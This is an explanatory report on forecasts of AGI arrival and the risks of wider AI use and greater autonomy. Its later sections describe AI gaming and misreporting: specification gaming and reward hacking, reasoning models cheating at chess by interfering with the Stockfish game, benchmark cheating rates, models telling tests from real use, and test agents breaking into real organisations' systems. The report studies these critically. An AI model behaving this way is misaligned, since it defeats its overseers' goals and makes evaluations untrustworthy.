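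The weak version requires a single system to pass a text-only Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person. The system must also resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on the mathematics section of an American university entrance exam, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from limited play. The stronger version requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, score highly on a broad set of exam questions, and solve interview-level programming problems. It must also assemble a complicated model car by following the instructions.

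In July 2026, the Metaculus forecast was August 2028 for weak AGI, with about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for a stronger version, with about 1,900. Sarma and colleagues report that by 2025, estimates for similar milestones had fallen from about 50 years away to about five, even when the criteria included robotics.

The Metaculus date of October 2032 is almost 18 years earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute's median, but its conditions don't require the system to do anybody's job. A machine could build the model car and pass the exams but be unable to run a client meeting. Today's models would easily pass several of the weak question's tests, so forecasters may partly be predicting when somebody will run the whole set on one system.

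### Extending the trend in time horizons

A trend in measured performance can also yield a date. METR estimated that the leading model of February 2026 had a 50 per cent time horizon of about 12 hours. A person who works 40 hours a week for 50 weeks works 2,000 hours a year. The number of doublings from one to the other is

log₂(2,000 / 12) ≈ 7.4.

At four months per doubling, close to the recent pace, this takes about 30 months and ends in mid-2028. At seven months, METR's original estimate, it ends in mid-2030, and at twelve months in mid-2033.

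The calculation assumes that the trend continues at a steady rate, although it has already changed speed once. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined in April 2026. The starting point is also uncertain, because METR's range for that model was 5 to 66 hours. Starting at 5 hours would require about 1.3 more doublings, and starting at 66 hours about 2.5 fewer.

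A 50 per cent success rate would be a poor standard for a year's work. In April 2026 the longest time horizon at 80 per cent success was 1.5 hours, compared with 12 hours at 50 per cent, so reaching year-long tasks at the higher rate would take three more doublings.

| Time per doubling | Year-long task, 50 per cent success | Year-long task, 80 per cent success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | mid-2028 | mid-2029 |
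| 7 months | mid-2030 | early 2032 |
| 12 months | mid-2033 | mid-2036 |

The kind of task matters most, and arithmetic can't correct for it. A year in most jobs includes much that METR's tasks leave out, such as working out what the goal should be, learning from colleagues and recovering when a plan fails. METR's measurements also stop being reliable at 16 hours, and a 2,000-hour task is 125 times as long. The Second Thoughts blog post *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* complained in 2025 that people had taken METR's first graph as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years. In the post's view, the graph provided little information about AGI except some evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. The pace has since increased, which weakens the evidence against those forecasts, but the graph still provides little information about AGI.

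### The AI Futures Project changes its mind twice

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, adds a feedback effect to the trend, in which AI does more of the work of improving AI as it gets better. The group's April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, describes AI fully automating coding in 2027 and soon afterwards becoming far more capable than people.

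By the end of the year the group had moved its forecast dates later. The new milestone was an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Isshiki (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, gives the new model's central dates as May 2031 for the automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, which the group defines as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Isshiki attributes the delay to shortages of electricity, data centres and chips. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) instead attributes much of it to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it fully automated coding.

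In August 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates slightly earlier. In November, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There’s No Time* quotes the conclusions of the AI Futures Project's next update, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. All the project's forecasters now thought that a "superhuman AI researcher", a system able to take over AI research, would probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance of AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. One of them, Eli Lifland, had previously expected the superhuman researcher around 2030.

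These milestones differ, so the dates don't form a single series. But within twelve months the group moved its expectations several years later and then several years earlier, and it names a single report as the main reason for the second move. Kokotajlo had put the chance of acceleration this fast at only about 4 per cent. Forecasts that change this much because of one piece of evidence deserve a wide margin of error. Mowshowitz, who also expects rapid progress, puts the chance of the superhuman researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent and worries that others are overreacting. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) found that even most people who fear an AI takeover expected the extreme dangers to be a few years away, not a few months.

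The November forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, although AI Futures Project would like that to happen. Its other 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, recommends that the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

### Five futures for 2030

Scenario planners describe several futures so that governments can test policies against each one, rather than trying to name the most likely date. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, presents five futures that differ in what AI can do, how much freedom people give it, and how countries and companies respond.

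| Scenario | Leading AI by 2030 | Autonomy people grant | Outlook to 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | writes nearly all code but remains weak at open-ended work and new ideas | little, because of law, public opposition and unreliability | modest growth unless adoption becomes easier; a late breakthrough could surprise institutions |
| Open Frontier | the same | often considerable, mainly in digital industries | a lasting boost to growth, with more job losses |
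| Augmented Growth | matches an average person on most cognitive tasks and completes month-long projects | limited, with people involved in most tasks | economy up to a third larger over the decade; people may not keep their role |
| Transformation Economy | the same, from 2029 | high, with agents running whole projects and people approving strategy | large-scale automation of physical work looks increasingly likely |
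| Take-Off | outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029 | very high, with people approving advice they barely understand | decades of science in a few years; in the worst case, a threat to human survival |

The office built the first version of these scenarios in 2023 with more than 70 experts. Five uncertainties with two extremes each gave 32 combinations. The office removed the incoherent ones, and experts chose five of the remaining 13 by vote. The office rewrote the scenarios for 2026 and replaced one. It attaches no probabilities to the scenarios and leaves out anything the British government might do, so they cannot turn out right or wrong in the way a survey median can.

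The scenarios are useful here mainly because they separate what AI can do from what it is allowed to do. AI is as capable in Slow Burn as in Open Frontier, and as capable in Augmented Growth as in Transformation Economy. In the last pair, what employers, courts and the public allow determines whether the systems assist people or replace them. British unemployment stays stable in Augmented Growth, where they assist people, and reaches recession levels in Transformation Economy, where they replace them.

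The middle scenarios require slower progress than they might seem to. If METR's time horizon doubled only once a year from February 2026, which is far slower than any pace METR has measured, it would reach 192 hours by February 2030, more than a working month. But the scenarios describe AI working dependably in most remote jobs, and even fast growth in the time horizon would not guarantee that.

### Why change could be slow

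*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, presents the best-known case for gradual change. They separate three stages that forecasts often merge: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, and people and organisations reorganise their work around the products. The last stage can go only as fast as institutions change. For example, factories that replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little at first. Large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned buildings and production lines around a separate motor for each machine.

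They also warn against confusing the number of users with the amount of use. They cite a survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but its use amounted to only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. They expect adoption to be slower still in fields where errors are dangerous, because regulators and professionals there rightly want proof of reliability first.

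Scott Alexander accepts that adoption takes time but expects AI to be adopted faster than personal computers were. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 50 per cent chance that AI will be able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, and an even chance that it will actually do half of those jobs less than ten years after it becomes able to. Personal computers took about 20 years to go from invaluable in most jobs to present in most of them, and he argues that AI has so far spread faster in nearly every respect. Together, his two central estimates put AI doing half of knowledge work around 2044. On that view, AI could be able to do most office jobs in the mid-2030s while people still hold them.

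The Forecasting Research Institute's experts also expect AI to have large effects before AGI. They gave a 35 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would rank with electricity as a technology of the century, and another 35 per cent chance that it would rank higher, alongside agriculture or even the rise of humans.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for hospitals, courts and large companies, and weaker for AI companies, which can adopt a new model the day they finish it and already have programmers used to working with agents. If rapid progress starts there, slow adoption elsewhere would delay its economic effects but not the progress itself.

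Progress could also slow. Training larger models requires more chips, electricity and data, and the UK scenarios describe how each might run short. In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because of scarce computing power, the limits of current designs, and a lack of good data on specialised work. In Open Frontier, a conflict disrupts the supply of chips. Alexander also expects a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028, and gives it as one reason his dates might be too early.

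Reinforcement learning may have provided a boost that developers cannot repeat. A company that spends 1 per cent of its computing budget on it can increase that spending fiftyfold by moving money from other uses, but once reinforcement learning takes half the budget, spending on it can grow little faster than the budget itself. For this reason, the blog post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* expected horizons to return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written a series on AI and computing power, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. Even so, the same blog post considered the current pace suggestive of AGI in about three years.

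### Will AI speed up its own development?

The main reply to these arguments is that AI can help remove the obstacles. If AI does more of the research, it may find training methods that need fewer chips and less data, and the improved AI can then do more research. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and they call the extreme version an intelligence explosion.

An explosion requires AI progress to keep accelerating. Each improvement in AI must speed up further progress by more than the increasing difficulty of the problems slows it down. A one-time speed-up would only bring milestones forward. For example, if the rate of progress doubled in 2026 and stayed there, a milestone due in 2036 would arrive in 2031.

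METR's November report is the best evidence of a speed-up so far. Its central measurement, according to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about it several times.

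The report surprised people who follow the subject closely. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. As recently as May, METR had agreed, in a review of an Anthropic risk report, that the catastrophic risk from automated AI research was very low.

There are several reasons not to extend the line much further. Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. Anthropic's researchers still used AI mostly as an assistant, and much of the evidence comes from models the company has not released. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the company's cuts to the published report in a statement that ETV Bharat's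 *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, but conceded that the cuts made METR's work harder to check.

Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR regarded these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they are accurate, the company might be improving its models only about twice as fast. Suppose AI makes half of the work 12 times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, perhaps because researchers have to wait for experiments to run. The whole project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 0.54, of the original time, a speed-up of about 1.85. Even if AI did its half instantly, the project would go only twice as fast.

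The main dispute is whether AI can also shrink the other half. Experiments need chips, and a thousand AI researchers sharing the same chips may spend most of their time waiting to use them. But they might also design smaller experiments and waste fewer of them. Alexander says he doesn't know what happens when there is far more research talent than computing power, and doubts that anyone else does. The UK scenarios allow for both outcomes. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, agents automate much of AI research but with diminishing returns, while in Take-Off the same automation leads to rapid improvement.

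Naam considers forecasts of imminent superintelligence badly wrong. His figures for real tasks at OpenAI show slower growth than METR's trend, but his findings do not directly contradict METR's. He used data from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic had published nothing as detailed, while METR studied only Anthropic. He also looked at real tasks, whereas METR used benchmarks, and a company's models can improve faster on benchmarks while its agents remain unreliable in everyday work. Comparable data from all three companies would show whether Anthropic is unusual or benchmark scores are misleading.

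### How recent short-range forecasts have fared

So far, only forecasts for the next year or two can be scored, and those about benchmarks have often been too cautious. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest 80 per cent time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Almost all the progress that the experts had expected over eight months had happened in less than three weeks. In a separate 2026 report on the future of AI research, the institute concluded that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

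Forecasts of what AI does outside benchmarks have tended to overestimate progress. When the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*, it found that events were moving at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, but Second Thoughts pointed out that this figure mostly reflected benchmark scores and data centre construction. The AI Futures Project also estimated that AI was speeding up research by only 17 per cent as much as the scenario had predicted. Both estimates are now out of date. AI companies' revenue is ahead of the scenario's forecast, and if METR is right about Anthropic, the acceleration of research is five months ahead.

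One group of forecasters expected rapid progress, and Epoch AI found that the group's median forecasts for 2025 were mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research. Half of these forecasters also expected HLMI by 2030, and 90 per cent expected it by 2040. Their accuracy is only a modest reason to take those dates seriously, because someone who expects progress to stall in 2028 could have made the same predictions for 2025 by extending the recent trend for a year.

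## What risks are expected from wider use of AI?

Some expected harms from AI do not depend on when AGI arrives, because they come from systems that already do many tasks for many people. These include misuse, large-scale persuasion, job losses and dependence on a few companies' models. The largest public trial of biological misuse found no clear effect, but it used models that are now old. Experiments have shown that AI can out-persuade experts, though the effect fades. Economists disagree about whether AI is causing a fall in jobs for young workers. Concern about dependence still rests more on reasoning than on recorded failures.

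### Why wide scope is itself a risk

A chess engine produces only chess moves, so the worst a bug can do is make it lose a game. It can't give dangerous medical advice, for example. Its programmers can also test it in millions of games under the same rules its users play by.

Anyone who uses a general-purpose model has access to all its skills. A scammer targeting people in five languages once needed translators, a writer and a programmer, but one model can now do all three jobs passably. Developers can block some requests, but a skill such as writing a convincing letter to a customer is equally useful to honest and dishonest users.

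An error in a single AI model could also disrupt a large part of the economy if many companies rely on that model. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) describes how companies could adapt one underlying model for search, customer service, advertising, design and manufacturing.

Testing cannot cover every use. In 2016 the National Science and Technology Council described the difficulty of moving AI from the "closed world" of the laboratory to an "open world" where unpredictable things happen. Its discussion of fairness gave an example of what can go wrong without extensive testing. A program captioned a high percentage of photographs accurately in tests, but it labelled some close-ups of dark-skinned people "gorilla". Andrew Moore, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, recommended listing every bad outcome that might occur and writing a test for each.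 Such a list is hard to write even for a program that only captions photographs, and nobody could complete one for a model that does thousands of tasks.

Rare faults matter more when more people use AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, reports that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in 100,000, testers who try 10,000 typical requests have only about a 10 per cent chance (1 − e^−0.1) of seeing at least one. If 700 million people each make one request a week, the same model will give about 7,000 dangerous answers a week. The report also found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes test results less reliable.

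### Misuse and the biology trial

Criminals already use AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images, according to Bengio and colleagues, although nobody has good data on how often this happens. AI companies have also found attackers, some with links to governments, using their models in cyberattacks. Biological weapons could do far more damage. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons.

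Those tests mostly measure what a model knows. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that knowledge helps people do laboratory work. The researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resembled some of the steps in making a virus. They randomly assigned 76 people to a group that could use the internet without AI, and 77 to a group that could also use the leading models of mid-2025. The filters that normally block dangerous requests were off. Nobody taught the participants any laboratory methods.

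Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance.

Too few people in either group finished for this to show that AI was useless. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Their results are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6.

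Partial progress gives some evidence that AI helped. People with AI did better on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69 per cent of them grew cells, a basic task, compared with 55 per cent of those without AI. An analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that people with AI did about 1.4 times as well on a typical task, but the range of its estimate again included no benefit.

Laboratory work depends on practical skill, which is the best reason to doubt that AI makes novices dangerous. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. The models often gave wrong details for one of the harder tasks, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less.

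It is unknown how far these findings apply to later models. GPT-5, the newest OpenAI model in the trial, arrived only about two weeks before the trial ended. GPT-6 Astra scores 17 points higher than GPT-5 on Epoch AI's capability index, a gap nearly as large as that between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A newer model might not make the same errors, and people with more practice might get more out of it. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. They also studied only novices, so the trial provides no evidence about people with scientific training. On the other hand, they supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

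### Persuasion

Persuading a million people one at a time has always required many skilled talkers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether AI could replace them. In three of their four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The table gives the average shift in agreement, compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics.

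| Persuader | Shift in agreement |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

The researchers gave the debaters several advantages. The debaters helped choose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. No individual debater or member of the public did better than the AI's average.

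The AI was more persuasive than the debaters mainly because it said more. Its replies averaged 294 words and started in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across all the groups, making more claims was associated with being more persuasive, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

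*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites earlier experiments that also found that facts matter more for persuasion than the size of the model or tailoring messages to the individual, although studies disagree about tailoring. If facts are what persuade people, much of a model's power to persuade comes from its wide knowledge. The models in these experiments were general-purpose and could offer facts on all ten policies.

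In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by about 21 pence. The canvassers' firm had spent seven years raising money for that charity.

However, five to ten months later, the AI's shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The participants had also agreed to a paid study, and few voters would spend 15 minutes on a stranger's messages. The experiments therefore show that AI can out-argue experts in text, but not that it can swing an election. They also tested only one conversation per topic, whereas many people talk to chatbots every day.

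### Jobs for young workers

A program that only reads invoices threatens one kind of clerical work, but a general-purpose model can do parts of many office jobs. Beginners may be most at risk, because employers tend to give them routine tasks that are easy to describe and check.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for this effect in American payroll records covering at least 3.5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work language models could affect and divided them into five groups. From November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10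 ≈ 0.81).

Experienced workers in the same occupations had no such gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. It was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to support their own work.

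Lambert and Schindler propose in *The Broken Ladder* (2026) that much of the fall in junior hiring comes from remote work. Beginners need supervision and learn from colleagues, and both are harder at a distance. The jobs that people can do from home are largely the jobs that AI can do. Rankings of occupations by these two measures have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean the same order.

Researchers examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. High exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted, on its own, a fall of around 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who were juniors. When they considered both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

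The timing also counts against AI as the original cause. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that the junior share of hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI* (2026) describes research by the economist Joshua Mask, who found lower earnings among new workers in jobs suited to remote work but no consistent harm from exposure to AI.

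Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation with Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work. The table compares employment growth for people aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations.

| What the comparison holds constant | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | 9.1 points |
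| Remote work, share of graduates and sensitivity to interest rates | 8.0 points, not statistically significant |

Remote work alone explains little of the gap in these data, while education explains about half. The effect of education is hard to interpret because graduates may be facing a weak job market for reasons other than AI, or AI may be especially good at the kind of knowledge universities teach.

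Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted how many young people had jobs, while Lambert and Schindler studied the junior share of new hires, using data that ended in 2025. In the payroll data, the gap grew from 15 per cent in July 2025 to 19 per cent in June 2026. This continued growth fits the spread of AI better than a shift to remote work that began in 2020, although firms may have been slow to adjust. Both could also be contributing, since remote work turned many office tasks into digital files that a machine can process.

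The 19 per cent gap therefore describes what happened in these firms and does not measure how many jobs AI took. It is larger than the gap in national surveys, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused it.

### Dependence on a few models

Developing a leading model could already cost hundreds of millions of dollars by early 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition of Bengio's review. Large companies can spread that cost over more customers, which makes it hard for small ones to compete. The Government Office for Science expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI towards 2030.

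In a hypothetical example, ten banks each use their own fraud-detection model, and each model fails on one day in a hundred. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten models fail on the same day is one in 10^20. If the banks all switch to one shared model that is equally reliable, the chance that all ten banks are affected on the same day rises to one in a hundred. No bank would notice the added danger in its own records, because its own failure rate would be unchanged.

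*The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has identified reliance on a few AI suppliers as a possible threat to the whole financial system. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that AI agents that react alike could all buy or sell at once and move markets faster than human traders would. A supplier also has power over the businesses that build on its model, because it can cut off their access.

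The Government Office for Science lists human dependence on AI among the risks that could do significant harm even if AI improves little. Dependence can cause harm when people stop checking answers or cannot tell when an answer is wrong. In persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

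There is little evidence of actual damage. The warnings about finance rely partly on a comparison with cloud computing, where many firms already share a few suppliers, and the *International AI Safety Report* found little research on how to predict or prevent such failures in AI. Competition may also reduce the risk. The Government Office for Science expects many abilities to become cheap and widely available once they are no longer at the frontier, which would give firms other models to switch to. But a bank that discovers a fault in its model cannot test and install a replacement the same day.

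### How the worries of 2016 turned out

The White House report of 2016 was concerned mainly with fairness, safety outside the laboratory and the wages of low-paid workers.

The National Science and Technology Council already had reason to worry about fairness. It cited an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica that had found evidence of racial bias in a commercial tool some judges used to predict reoffending. The council also feared that hiring programs would learn to repeat biased past decisions. It explained that bias can arise unintentionally, as when a program that looks for false names learns to treat unusual first names as suspicious and wrongly flags members of small ethnic groups. Bengio and colleagues left bias out of their 2026 edition to concentrate on newer risks, although the problem remained unsolved.

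The worry about safety outside the laboratory also proved justified. In the 2023 Cruise accident, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the Cruise car's path, the kind of situation the council had in mind. Developers have since also had to deal with general-purpose systems that act outside their instructions.

The forecast about wages has not come true so far. The council expected automation to hurt lower-wage jobs most and to widen the gap between less and more educated workers. Instead, the clearest warning signs are in office work, including software development, where many jobs require a degree, and they have appeared more in hiring than in pay. Electricians, janitors and construction labourers are among the workers least exposed to language models. However, some exposed jobs, such as customer service, are not well paid, and the forecast could still prove right if robots become good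 at manual work.

The council partly foresaw misuse, since it expected AI to play a growing role in cyberattacks and discussed its use in weapons. But its report had no chapter on persuasion or on dependence on a few suppliers. Anyone who expected a separate system for each task could easily overlook both risks, because a system built for one task could not argue about every policy or fail in a bank and a hospital at the same time.

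## What risks are expected from greater autonomy, and which have appeared?

A chatbot's wrong answer does no harm until somebody acts on it, but an agent acts on its own answers, so it can mistakenly delete a file or send a payment before anyone has read them. Researchers expect small errors to add up over long tasks, agents to reach goals in ways nobody intended, and people to check less as handing over work gets easier. Some argue that these problems could eventually leave humans unable to control AI systems. Such a loss of control is still a forecast, but in 2026 agents under test at two leading companies broke into the systems of real organisations, and both companies paused some of their work.

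### How small errors add up

If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and a single failure ruins the result, the chance of completing the task is p^n. An agent that gets 99 per cent of its steps right therefore completes a 100-step task only about 37 per cent of the time.

| Reliability per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 54% | 5% | almost 0 |
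| 99% | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 37% |

An agent that makes a tenth as many errors per step can complete tasks ten times as long at the same rate of success. An improvement from 99 to 99.9 per cent, which looks trivial on a short test, can therefore make an agent usable for long projects. To show how reliable people are, *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay against building AGI, notes that they often complete tasks of 20 steps, which they would fail about half the time if they got only 97 per cent of the steps right.

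The formula assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. If an agent repairs a share c of its errors, the chance of a lasting error at each step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − c). With 99 per cent reliability per step, an agent that repairs half of its errors completes about 61 per cent of 100-step tasks. If it repairs nine errors in ten, it completes about 90 per cent.

METR's results suggest that something like this happens. Its curve for Claude Opus 4.5 gives a success rate of about 71 per cent on one-hour tasks. If eight-hour tasks were each eight such tasks in a row, with independent errors, the model would complete about 7 per cent of them, but the curve gives 43 per cent. The model may be repairing many of its errors. Failures may also cluster in particular tasks, as GPT-5's did near its time horizon. Eight-hour tasks also differ from a series of one-hour tasks,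 so the comparison can't separate these explanations.

An agent can correct only the errors it recognises. If it misreads its instructions, it will check every later step against the wrong standard. The agent also needs time to undo the damage, which it has when editing a draft but not after sending money. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that when an agent delegates work, each sub-agent is another thing that can fail, and stopping the first agent may not stop the ones it has started.

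### Reaching a goal in the wrong way

An agent can also carry out every step competently and still produce a result its designers did not want. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an influential research agenda on AI accidents, called one form of this "reward hacking". In one of its examples, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can earn the reward by closing its eyes instead of cleaning the room. Specification gaming is the broader term for meeting a literal goal or score in a way the designers did not intend.

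Specification gaming arises because a score is only a substitute for what people want. A stronger system explores more options, so it is more likely than a weak one to find cases where the two differ. Greater skill can therefore make specification gaming worse, even though it reduces accumulated errors.

Chess engines mostly avoid the problem because they can only choose legal moves and their goal, winning the game, is what their users want. A general-purpose agent with the same goal may also have access to the computer running the game.

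Rates of specification gaming vary widely between tests. *Every Model Cheats* (2026), a study of cheating on cybersecurity tasks, cites METR's finding that leading models cheated in 0.7 per cent of runs on a general set of tasks and in over 30 per cent on research engineering tasks. It also describes a benchmark on which the cheating rates of 13 models ranged from 0 per cent, for the newest Claude models, to 13.9 per cent. Closing loopholes in the test environment cut the behaviour by 88 per cent, though designers can close only the loopholes they know about.

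Language models can also game specifications after training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes this from reward hacking during training and tests it in eight settings, of which only three involve code. In one of the others, a model answers a multiple-choice question after learning that a wrong answer will probably score highly. If it picks that answer, it will probably score well without giving the person who asked a correct answer.

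### The chess experiment of 2025

The best-known demonstration uses chess, an old test of machine intelligence. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues at Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, told language models to win against the chess engine Stockfish. None of the models could realistically outplay it, and some interfered with the game instead.

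The reasoning models o1-preview, from OpenAI, and R1, from DeepSeek, tried to cheat at chess without any suggestion from the researchers. According to Morris (2025), in the Fortune article *Sore loser*, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only when prompted. Xataka On's *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess* gives rates of 37 per cent for o1-preview and 11 per cent for R1. MIT Technology Review reported the counts in March 2025 as 45 of 122 games for o1-preview and 11 of 74 for R1. The o1-preview count matches the 37 per cent rate, but the R1 count comes to 15 per cent, not 11. Most of o1-preview's attempts failed, and it "won" only seven games this way.

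OpenAI's later model o3 did it far more often. *Every Model Cheats* puts the rate at 88 per cent of runs, while *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) gives 74 per cent for o3 and 8 per cent for DeepSeek R1. The lower figures probably come from a stricter count. Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, object that Palisade counted merely unexpected moves as hacks because the model might be trying to confuse the engine. A simpler explanation is that the model played a bad move. They accept the claim that o3 "often" cheats, but 8 per cent is weak support for saying the same of R1.

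Other critics objected to the instructions, which asked the models to win without saying they had to do so by playing. A programmer testing the software, they argued, might change the game for innocent reasons. The researchers replied that chess has well-known rules, that the models know them, and that most models did not interfere with the game by default. An instruction to win at chess normally means winning by chess moves, but the experiment would be more convincing if some versions had explicitly forbidden anything else.

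In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed Palisade's experiment and 18 other studies. They judged that the experiment did measure specification gaming, but criticised its prompting and small number of variations. It also used a single artificial setting with nothing at stake. Palisade's researchers did not claim otherwise. They said that a machine takeover was not imminent and that their worry was AI spreading faster than people learn to make it safe.

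The experiment is good evidence that some models pursue a stated goal by means that the person who set the goal would reject, but it provides almost no evidence about why. A model that alters a game it cannot win may have no aim beyond that game.

### Why people stop checking

A person who reviewed each step could catch many of these failures, but that review gets relatively more expensive as agents get cheaper. Suppose an agent does a job for $20 and a person spends 15 minutes checking the result, which costs another $10. Checking is then a third of the total cost. If the agent's price falls to $1, checking is $10 of the $11 total, and a competitor who skips it can do the job for $1.

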